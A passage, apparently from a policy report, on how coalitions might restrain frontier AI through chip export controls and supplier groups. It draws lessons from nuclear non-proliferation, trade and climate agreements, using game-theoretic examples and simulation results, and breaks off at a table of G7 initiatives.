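A tariff affects only countries that want to sell to a coalition's members. But a coalition that controls something outsiders need can slow their programmes without their consent, and it can offer the same supplies to countries that join. Countries that coordinate their export controls for this purpose form a supplier group.

Gan's formula for the catch-up time gives a rough idea of how long such controls might delay a follower. In the earlier example, a follower six months behind needed 12 months to catch up with a leader that had halted. If a chip shortage halved the follower's own research, it would need about 16 months. If the shortage also halved the rate at which it learned from the leader, it would need 24 months.

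### What makes a supply controllable

Suppose five countries all sell a machine that an outsider needs. If only four refuse to sell, the fifth takes their customers and the outsider still gets its machine. This is a weakest-link problem, because the four refusals accomplish almost nothing without the fifth. If the outsider instead needs five different parts and each country is the only maker of one, any of the five can stop the outsider alone. A supplier group is therefore strongest when a product takes several steps to make and very few countries can perform each one.

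The suppliers also have to give up sales. If a sale earns the seller 10 and the outsider's progress then harms each of the five suppliers by 4, the seller gains 6 while the five together have a net loss of 10. Each would like the others to refuse to sell, just as each country in a climate agreement would like the others to cut emissions.

Even a united group of suppliers can lose control if outsiders find a substitute, and a shortage raises the reward for finding one. The group must also detect diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes goods on to a forbidden one. A small part with many ordinary uses is easier to move and hide than a reactor.

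### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear technology is the longest test of such controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. These five promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian programmes. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and parties that have the technology promise to share it.

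The treaty therefore offered members a club benefit (reactors and fuel) and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. Its membership grew for decades. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs, and France and China followed in 1992. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as they gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. About 190 countries now belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

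At first, suppliers also provided nuclear technology to countries outside the NPT. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not violated the NPT because it had never joined. In response, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in London in 1975. France was still outside the NPT, and the two superpowers were rivals, but all seven countries sold nuclear technology and wanted to prevent buyers from using it to make weapons.

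NSG members agree on guidelines, which each government applies through its own export laws rather than under a treaty. The G7 countries copied this arrangement for missile technology in 1987. Under the early NSG guidelines, a buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor but keep them out of its other nuclear sites. The NSG closed this large gap only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. It then required buyers without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, and members began to control ordinary industrial goods that could also help make a bomb. The group now has 48 members.

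### How far controls and alliances held back the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. But the failed forecast is weak evidence that the controls worked, because many countries may never have wanted the weapons enough to pay for them.

Some scholars have therefore compared countries that received nuclear help with those that did not. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if another state had helped them with the most sensitive steps, such as producing weapons-grade material. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that even civilian help made a weapons programme more likely, especially in countries under military threat. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) disputes this, partly on the grounds that a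 civilian programme attracts attention and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Civilian help was a reward for joining the NPT, and it worked against the treaty's purpose if Fuhrmann is right, but gave suppliers influence over their customers if Miller is.

Alliances probably mattered as well. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2014) found that countries under an ally's protection were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The United States used both its alliance and its influence over suppliers against South Korea's weapons programme, which began in the early 1970s, when American troops were leaving. South Korea had arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States pressed both governments to cancel the sale and warned South Korea that their whole security relationship was at stake. South Korea gave up the plant in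 1976. The threat worked because South Korea, unlike a rival, depended on American protection.

Controls slowed Pakistan but did not stop it. France had also agreed to sell Pakistan a plutonium plant, but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was trying another method, enriching uranium with centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, brought home stolen centrifuge designs, and Pakistan bought the parts piece by piece from foreign companies. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

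Khan then became a supplier himself. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using a factory in Malaysia and middlemen in Dubai, both outside the NSG. It operated for well over a decade before Western governments intercepted a shipload of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that many countries can build basic centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, controls on parts can only delay a determined government.

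In 2008 the NSG's members weakened it by exempting India from the rule requiring inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites. The United States, which wanted closer relations with India, persuaded the group to grant the exemption. India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its halt on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. The NSG decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted before giving way.

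Supporters of the exemption argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. But India could now import fuel for its civilian reactors and save its own scarce uranium for bombs. It also obtained the trade that other countries had received for giving up nuclear weapons. Countries have no reason to join a club for a benefit they can get from outside. China then supplied two more reactors to Pakistan, claiming that an older agreement covered them. No country left the NPT over the exemption, perhaps because few parties to the treaty wanted nuclear weapons anyway.

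### Who makes AI chips

Several countries competed to sell reactors, but only one or a few companies carry out each main step of AI chip production. MIRI describes this supply chain as follows.

| Step | Companies | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing the chips | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Fabricating the processors | Almost entirely TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
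| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |

An outsider needs every step of chip production, so the Netherlands or Taiwan could in principle block it alone. Blocking memory would require South Korea and the United States to act together. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider needs a constant supply, whereas a country that has built a bomb can keep it for decades. But unlike plutonium, chips can be rented over the internet. A company in Shanghai, for example, can use a data centre in Malaysia.

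The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. It coordinated these controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the December rule also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods, which lets the United States restrict sales by foreign companies that use its technology.

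A month later, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into one of three tiers with different access to chips. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, all partners of the United States, objected to being in the second tier. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

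### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials had advised that export controls did not cover computing as a service because the provider shipped nothing to the user. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that restricted companies had been renting capacity in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

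In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, introduced a rule intended to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing to certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says these customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

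Suppliers cannot escape the rule by not asking who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not give enough information about them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew who they were, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers access by a customer from an unrestricted country who is training a model for a Chinese company. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

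The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 750 of them would reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations that Scher and colleagues propose for AI training in about 39 days. In about five months, they could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The rule can hold back a company that wants to train the largest models, but it still allows work that an agreement to halt superintelligence would forbid.

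BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. Public evidence of diversion is patchy. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $12 billion would buy more than 380,000 H100s. If 1% of those were diverted, that would be five times the new threshold for rented chips.

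Nobody can yet judge the rule's effect, because data centres that already served restricted customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule may also face legal trouble. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for a law giving it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one, and Congress has not passed it.

The American government is divided over how many sales to give up. BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The United States still sells China some advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200.

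Bessent added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". He has a political interest in saying so, although MIRI also thinks China's progress is slow. The small number of orders could mean that Chinese chips are good enough for many uses, or that Beijing is accepting worse chips for now to give its own manufacturers customers. After four years of controls, Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind by ChinaTalk's estimate. They might have been closer without the controls, but the controls have not produced a lead of several years in AI itself.

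### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It grew from 7 signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the European Union's signature in June. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said that no existing group was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026).

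In Pax Silica's founding declaration, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". As a reward for trusted partners, they also say they will "endeavor" to provide access to the full range of AI technology, but they do not guarantee it.

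Ten participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The declaration defines the technologies and infrastructure that the signatories want to protect, including software, materials, ports and power supplies, and calls their protection a "shared endeavor". It also provides for working groups. Five have been proposed so far, including one on supply chain cooperation and another on the security of AI.

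Pax Silica protects supply chains but does not limit its members' own AI development, so it is not a restraint agreement. None of the five proposed groups would set such limits, and one would promote "pro-innovation" policy. In June, 35 countries signed a companion statement in favour of regulation that encourages growth (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). Helberg said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

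The coalition that signed the San Francisco Declaration is not yet much of a supplier group. Neither the Netherlands, which has the world's only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, nor Taiwan, which has the main maker of AI processors, signed it. The declaration contains no common list of controlled goods like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's and no promise to refuse particular sales. The controls that matter are still largely American, and they apply to members too. In the same week that Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel signed, the November rule imposed new licence requirements on chips going to Singapore and the Emirates. It also excluded Israeli chip designers from one of the ways to get easier treatment from chip factories. The rule may be justified if chips are being diverted through a member's territory, but it reduces the benefits of membership.

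Promised access to AI models is also uncertain. In June the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears that people who would misuse the models could get them. A government that had accepted limits on its own AI in return for access to American models would want protection against such an order.

### Chips for Peace

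In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposes a coalition of the United States and its allies. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to protect public safety and global security, and would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate their control over the chip supply chain to prevent outsiders from undercutting these commitments.

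Each commitment supports the others. Denying chips to outsiders would reduce the competitive disadvantage that members take on by regulating themselves, and sharing the benefits would give countries a reason to join. The members' own limits would also make the denial easier to justify, because the coalition would be asking outsiders to accept rules that it already follows. Pax Silica has elements of chip denial and benefit sharing, but it lacks limits on its own members.

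MIRI's proposal offers similar rewards. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with technology and costs. These rewards suit countries with no chance of building frontier AI, since they give up little and gain computing power they could not otherwise afford. They would do less for China, which already has large clusters and wants to control its own.

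### Whether denial drives the excluded country away

Chinese officials and state media object to this approach. Tseng reports in The Epoch Times that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and rejecting "exclusive groupings". Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of a market, without preserving America's lead. Beijing wants the controls lifted, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them, and may see an invitation to restrain itself as another attempt to keep it behind.

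The faster the excluded country's industry grows, the sooner self-sufficiency would defeat the controls. Suppose a country makes 20 units of computing a year and would import another 80, but a ban cuts off the imports. If its industry then grows by 60% a year, it will reach 100 units in about three and a half years. But if its total supply would have grown by 30% a year without the ban, it will need almost eight years to catch up to that higher level. After that, the coalition can neither punish the country by withholding chips nor reward it by supplying them. The country's homemade chips would also lack any monitoring mechanism that the coalition had built into its own, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

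Defenders of the controls can reply that China was seeking self-sufficiency well before 2022. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, already aimed to replace foreign chips. The controls may have made that effort more urgent, but lifting them would probably not end it. A delay of a few years may also be enough if the most dangerous systems are close and governments use the time to make them safer or negotiate limits. The nuclear record partly supports this. Controls delayed Pakistan's bomb but did not prevent it, and Pakistan's illicit suppliers went on to serve other countries.

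Another reply is that denying a country supplies can help bring it into the coalition, if the coalition promises to end the denial when the country joins. MIRI wants China to be a founding member, with the controls directed at countries that stay outside. The Soviet Union helped found the NSG, which shows that a rival can help run a supplier group when it has supplies of its own to withhold. But the United States has not offered to end its chip controls if China joins an agreement. BIS describes the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to stop China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". The controls would still apply if China accepted every limit that MIRI proposes. To use chips to bring China into an agreement, Washington would have to say which limits and inspections China must accept for the controls to end, and say so while China still wants to buy.

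## How a small coalition can grow

Penalties on outsiders add up as more countries impose them, so a coalition too weak to attract anyone today may succeed once it has a few more members. Each country that joins this way makes joining more attractive to the next, and accepts the same limits as the founders. A coalition can also grow by asking less of its members.

### When each entry makes the next more attractive

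Suppose that joining an agreement costs a country 10 and that its own restraint brings it a direct benefit of 2. Each member also imposes a penalty of 2 on every outsider, which a country escapes by joining. If n countries are already in, an outsider that joins gains

2 + 2n − 10 = 2n − 8.

This is positive once more than four countries have joined. A member that leaves faces penalties from the other n − 1 members, so it gains 2n − 10 by staying.

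| Members already in | Outsider gains by joining | Member gains by staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −8 | – |
| 3 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 8 |

With five members, each member does equally well inside and outside, so the coalition holds together only because the example again assumes that an indifferent country stays in. A sixth country gains 2 by joining. After that, no member wants to leave, and all the other outsiders join too.

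In a coalition of four, each member would gain 2 by leaving if it expected no one else to join, but does better by staying if it expects a fifth country to join and others to follow. If there are ten countries in all, the agreement is stable with either no members or all ten, so the hard part is getting the first five to join together.

Penalties can bring every country into an agreement whether or not the agreement is worth having. If each country's restraint is worth 2 to every country, full membership leaves each of the ten with 20 − 10 = 10. If each country's restraint is worth 2 to itself but nothing to the others, all ten still join to escape the penalties, and each ends up with 2 − 10 = −8.

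Four founders who lack a fifth could soften the terms instead. If they ask for 10% less restraint, joining costs 9 and brings a direct benefit of 1.8, so an outsider gains 0.8 by joining. Ten countries that each accept 90% of the original restraint achieve more than twice as much as four that accept all of it. But two founders would have to ask for less than half the original restraint, and ten countries would then achieve less than five would on the original terms. Softer terms can also fail completely if the harm comes from a single dangerous project that they allow.

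### Where the chain of entries stops

Countries rarely face the same costs. Suppose five founders each face a cost of 10, and the five outsiders would face costs of 11, 13, 15, 19 and 19. An outsider joins if its cost is below 2 + 2n.

| Members already in | Outsiders join if their cost is below | Next outsider's cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | Joins |
| 6 | 14 | 13 | Joins |
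| 7 | 16 | 15 | Joins |
| 8 | 18 | 19 | Stays out |

The coalition stops at eight, but a small payment could bring in the last two countries. If the members paid one of them slightly more than 1, it would join. That would raise the limit to 20, and the other would then join without a payment. A small increase in cost at the start could also prevent any growth. If the first outsider's cost were 12.5 instead of 11, no country would join the founders.

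### Minimum participation clauses

Founders can protect themselves with a minimum participation clause, which keeps an agreement from binding anyone until a stated number or share of countries has joined. In the example where every country pays 10, a country that joins alone loses 8. If the agreement takes effect only once five countries have joined, a country can ratify early without risking that loss.

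A higher threshold protects members more but lets more countries block the agreement. If all ten countries must join and each one's restraint is worth 2 to every country, a refusal by the last country deprives the other nine of a net gain of 10 each. Together, they would pay it up to 90 to join. If they can drop the requirement and go ahead as a group of nine, they still gain 8 each, so they would pay at most 18. The veto is therefore strongest when the others can't easily change the rule.

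The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1%, so it could not block the agreement alone. But its withdrawal in 2001 gave Russia a veto, because the remaining industrialised countries had produced 63.9%, and only 46.5% without Russia's 17.4%. Once Australia had also refused to ratify, the others needed Japan too.

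Russia used its position to win concessions. In 2001 the other countries nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after countries adopted it. Russia gave up little in return, because its emissions had fallen far below its limit when the Soviet economy collapsed.

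A clause that counts countries gives no large country a special veto, but it can still cause a long delay. Kyoto's second round of limits, agreed in 2012, needed 144 ratifications. Ratifications came so slowly that the limits took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired. Countries can also work around a clause. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 needed acceptance by countries with 85% of the trade it covered. It never got that, but its members applied it "provisionally" from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995.

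### A few committed countries or a broad start

Founders can begin with a few countries willing to accept demanding limits, or with many countries and easy limits that they tighten later. The case for starting small begins with doubt about whether high compliance shows that a treaty works. Some legal scholars observed that countries usually keep their agreements without the threat of punishment, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that countries may comply because they agreed to little. In their analogy, a school orchestra could rehearse less and still play few wrong notes by switching to easier music.

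One measure of an agreement's depth is how far countries must depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, was shallow, because its limits left room for the total number of weapons to rise by 50–70%. Deeper agreements need stronger threats to enforce them. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period trade dispute is enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent dispute cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

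Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group might set and enforce stricter terms, which could more than make up for having fewer members. In 1996 they wrote that they did not know whether countries really had to choose between demanding terms and a large membership. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) makes a stronger case for starting small. In their account, committed countries set demanding terms first and let others join as they become more willing to cooperate.

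Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this conclusion to the assumption that all members must accept the same limit. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit to the one that wants the loosest, choose a single limit by majority vote. The sixth country's preferred limit wins because it is in the middle. If only the first five take part, the third country's stricter limit wins, so the smaller group gets a deeper agreement.

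If each member can accept a different limit, as under the Kyoto Protocol, a reluctant country can join without loosening anyone else's limit. Excluding that country would only lose the restraint it would have offered. But in Gilligan's model, if any country the proposer invites says no, the whole proposal fails and bargaining starts again. No country can refuse and then benefit while the others go ahead, so the model leaves out a large part of the free-rider problem at this stage.

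A loose limit on one capable developer of frontier AI could endanger everyone, so a single strict limit may be necessary, even though different limits could suit countries with different resources. This strengthens the case for starting with the countries most willing to accept a strict limit, but that works only if the group includes the countries that could build the dangerous systems. Starting with a broader group and tightening the limits later takes time. Trade negotiators took almost half a century to turn the GATT into the WTO, far longer than the 12 months that a halted leader stays ahead in Gan's main case.

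### The GATT, Kyoto and Paris

These three agreements started with different memberships and asked for different things.

| | GATT | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 23 founders in 1947 | 38 industrialised countries with emission limits in 1997 | Nearly every country in 2015 |
| What it asked for | Lower tariffs on members' goods | A collective cut of 5.2% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | A climate plan that each country writes for itself |
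| Later membership | 128 members by the end of 1994 | 36 countries completed the first round with limits, and fewer accepted a second | Still nearly universal, but the United States has left twice |

The GATT began with few countries by today's standards, but Gilligan notes that they were about 60% of the world's market economies and had an even larger share of those economies' trade. The founders didn't exclude countries for being too protectionist, and they gave former colonies easy entry. Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) likewise describes relatively low barriers to joining the institutions of that period.

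GATT members could deny outsiders their lower tariffs, so each new member made joining more valuable to the next. It also helped that developing countries often had to cut few tariffs. The GATT therefore gained members and deepened its tariff cuts at the same time. Average tariffs in the main trading countries fell from about 22% in 1947 to less than 5% after the last GATT negotiations, which ended in 1994.

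Those negotiations also made the rules easier to enforce. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once, according to Downs and colleagues. The WTO made approval of rulings and retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues treat this as evidence that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. Countries had little choice about accepting the new rules, because the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT when they joined the WTO, and a country that refused would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. But the stronger enforcement didn't last. Since 2019 the United States has left the WTO's appeals body without judges, so the losing side can again stall a case.

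Some evidence suggests that growth weakened the trade system. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a statistical study of trade flows, finds that the GATT and the WTO each had its largest effect on trade when it had the fewest members. The effect shrank as countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. But the finding is also consistent with Gilligan's view, because many late entrants were poor countries that had to change little. Their arrival would reduce the average effect even if the founders cooperated as deeply as before.

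Kyoto started with a smaller group and firmer obligations, but it had no trade penalty or large club benefit to draw in others. It also set no emission limits for developing countries, including China, whose emissions were growing fast. Canada's emissions rose well above its limit. In 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave, and its environment minister put the cost of buying enough permits to comply at about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused limits in the second round.

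All 36 countries that completed the first round met their obligations, some by buying permits. Their compliance illustrates the warning from Downs and colleagues. Former communist countries met their targets largely because their economies had collapsed, the 2008 recession helped others, and Canada, which faced a costly target, had left. The 36 countries produced less than a fifth of world emissions, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

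The Kyoto Protocol is a poor test of starting small, because it offered outsiders almost no reason to join later. It does show that firm limits alone don't make a coalition grow.

The Paris Agreement then brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Countries must submit plans and report on them, but they face no sanction for missing their targets. The agreement took effect in less than a year, even though it too required 55 countries with 55% of world emissions to join first. Countries are supposed to submit stronger plans every five years, so Paris tests the strategy of starting with broad membership and strengthening commitments later. Emissions have grown more slowly since 2015 than in the decade before, but they have not fallen, and cheaper solar power and batteries explain part of the slowdown. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again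 in January 2026. Most other countries stayed, perhaps because the agreement requires little of them.

### Simulating a club that grows

Saelen, Sprinz, Hovi and Underdal have used computer simulations to study how a climate club might grow. They first compared how far different founders could expand a club. After President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, they simulated clubs without American participation (*The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, 2018).

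In that earlier simulation, 141 countries decide whether to join, with the EU counting as one country. Each member must spend 1% of its national income on cutting emissions. If every country joined, the club would prevent climate damage worth 3% of world income. The founders are willing to start without promises from others, but they leave if the club makes them worse off than they would be without it. Every other country joins only if the benefits of membership exceed the costs for that country.

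Members also trade with each other on better terms, and this benefit increases with the size of the other members' economies. In some runs, members can promise to cut emissions more if a particular country joins. This increases that country's benefit from joining without linking climate policy to trade.

The table gives the share of world emissions that the final club covers, first without these promises and then with them. The trade benefit is what the United States and the EU would each gain in a club of two, as a share of national income.

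| Founders | No trade benefit | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0%, 0% | 41%, 47% | 47%, 77% | 100%, 100% |
| EU | 0%, 0% | 36%, 50% | 61%, 79% | 100%, 100% |
| United States and EU | 0%, 50% | 50%, 56% | 61%, 79% | 100%, 100% |
| China | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 76% | 0%, 100% |
| 30 countries most vulnerable to climate change | 0%, 30% | 30%, 44% | 30%, 80% | 30%, 100% |

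The 0.3% column is the most realistic, since one estimate put the gain from a transatlantic trade deal at 0.2–0.5% of national income. At 0.3%, the clubs attract a few large emitters but don't grow much further. At 0.75%, a chain of entries brings in every country in most cases, but the researchers call a trade benefit that large very optimistic.

The choice of founders matters because a large market attracts other countries. China is a weak founder on its own, but it is easy to recruit because it emits so much and is vulnerable enough to climate change that it gains a lot from its own cuts. The thirty most vulnerable countries produce only 1.5% of world income, so they have little to offer newcomers and, without promises, attract only China.

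Promises of deeper cuts work best alongside a trade benefit. With a benefit of 0.6%, they raise coverage from 47% to 77% when the United States starts alone. The simulation assumes that countries always keep these promises, but real promises have been less persuasive. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the EU offered to cut emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted the higher target.

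The simulation also leaves out leakage and cheating, so it probably overstates how easily clubs grow. Adding past military disputes makes deals between large emitters harder, mainly because of China's disputes with the United States and India. Halving the damage that a full club prevents leaves little cooperation unless the trade benefit is large. Increasing it by 50% raises participation or leaves it unchanged. This contradicts Barrett's finding that countries tend to cooperate least when they have most to gain. One reason is that more valuable cuts make the members' promises more attractive.

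Members could also pay countries to join. In *Side payments*, Saelen finds that one or two large emitters can start a club that grows to cover a substantial share of world emissions if the benefits of cutting emissions are about three times the cost. The payments would total tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Clubs grow larger if new members help pay for later ones, but fairness rules that restrict who can be paid make them somewhat smaller.

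### Countries that reject the terms or wait for better ones

Founders tend to choose terms that suit themselves, and a small bias can prevent any growth. In the example of outsiders with costs of 11, 13, 15, 19 and 19, if the founders' terms added 2 to each outsider's cost, the lowest cost would be 13. Five members can attract only countries with costs below 12, so no country would join, whereas three would have joined on the original terms.

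Latecomers may also object to the principle of an agreement. India, for example, rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Changing the terms to attract one group of countries can drive away another. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries from emissions limits, which made it acceptable to them but strengthened opposition in the United States. Months before negotiations ended, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that limited the emissions of rich countries but not those of developing countries.

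Founders could invite likely latecomers to help write the rules, or allow different obligations as Gilligan proposes. But if they improve the terms whenever a country refuses, other countries learn to wait. For example, the country with a cost of 15 would gain 1 a year by joining seven members. If it expects them to offer an extra 1.5 a year to a country that holds out, it loses 1 by waiting a year but gains an extra 1.5 every year afterwards. If every outsider reasons this way, the chain of entries stops before the terms improve.

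Countries have gained by waiting to join. Russia won concessions by delaying its ratification of Kyoto, and China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after rich countries had agreed to its fund. Members can discourage this by promising that any concession to a latecomer will also go to countries that joined earlier. Members then give up more with each concession, so outsiders have less reason to expect one. Waiting also becomes less attractive as the coalition grows, because each new member adds another penalty for staying out. A country whose participation is indispensable can still hold out, since the others need it more than they need to save money.

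Would-be founders may also wait. Kováč and Schmidt point out that a country that signs a long-term agreement gives up the chance to benefit from a later one as an outsider, so patient countries hold out for a large coalition. In their model, countries that delay by a year lose only that year of cooperation. With a fast-moving technology, delay could do more harm, because the parties might already have systems that the agreement was meant to prevent by the time they signed it.

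## What the G7 has started before, and what it has done on AI

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. The European Union also takes part. Six of the countries first met in 1975, during the recession that followed the oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The G7 has no formal powers and mainly coordinates its members' policies, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. A different member chairs it each year. France is the chair in 2026 and the United States in 2027.

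G7 leaders can promise to limit a technology, but each government has to carry out the promise under its own laws. An American president may need Congress for that, and the next president can drop the promise. Even so, the group has started several agreements that grew far beyond seven countries.

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the G7's members as "largely in control of the AI value chain". This is truer of AI models than of chips. The G7 countries are home to the leading American developers and to smaller ones such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and Japanese and German companies supply materials and optics for making them. But Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which control other steps in making AI chips, are not members. The EU's seat doesn't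 make up for the Netherlands' absence, because the Dutch government issues its own export licences. China, whose developers are the closest rivals to the American ones, is not a member either.

Within the G7, a limit on frontier AI would mostly restrict American companies, so the other six members could easily support it and the United States could easily block it.

### Four earlier initiatives

The G7 founded three of the agreements below and gave the tax agreement its decisive push after years of wider talks.

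| | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | Financial Action Task Force (1989) | Minimum corporate tax (2021) | Climate Club (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
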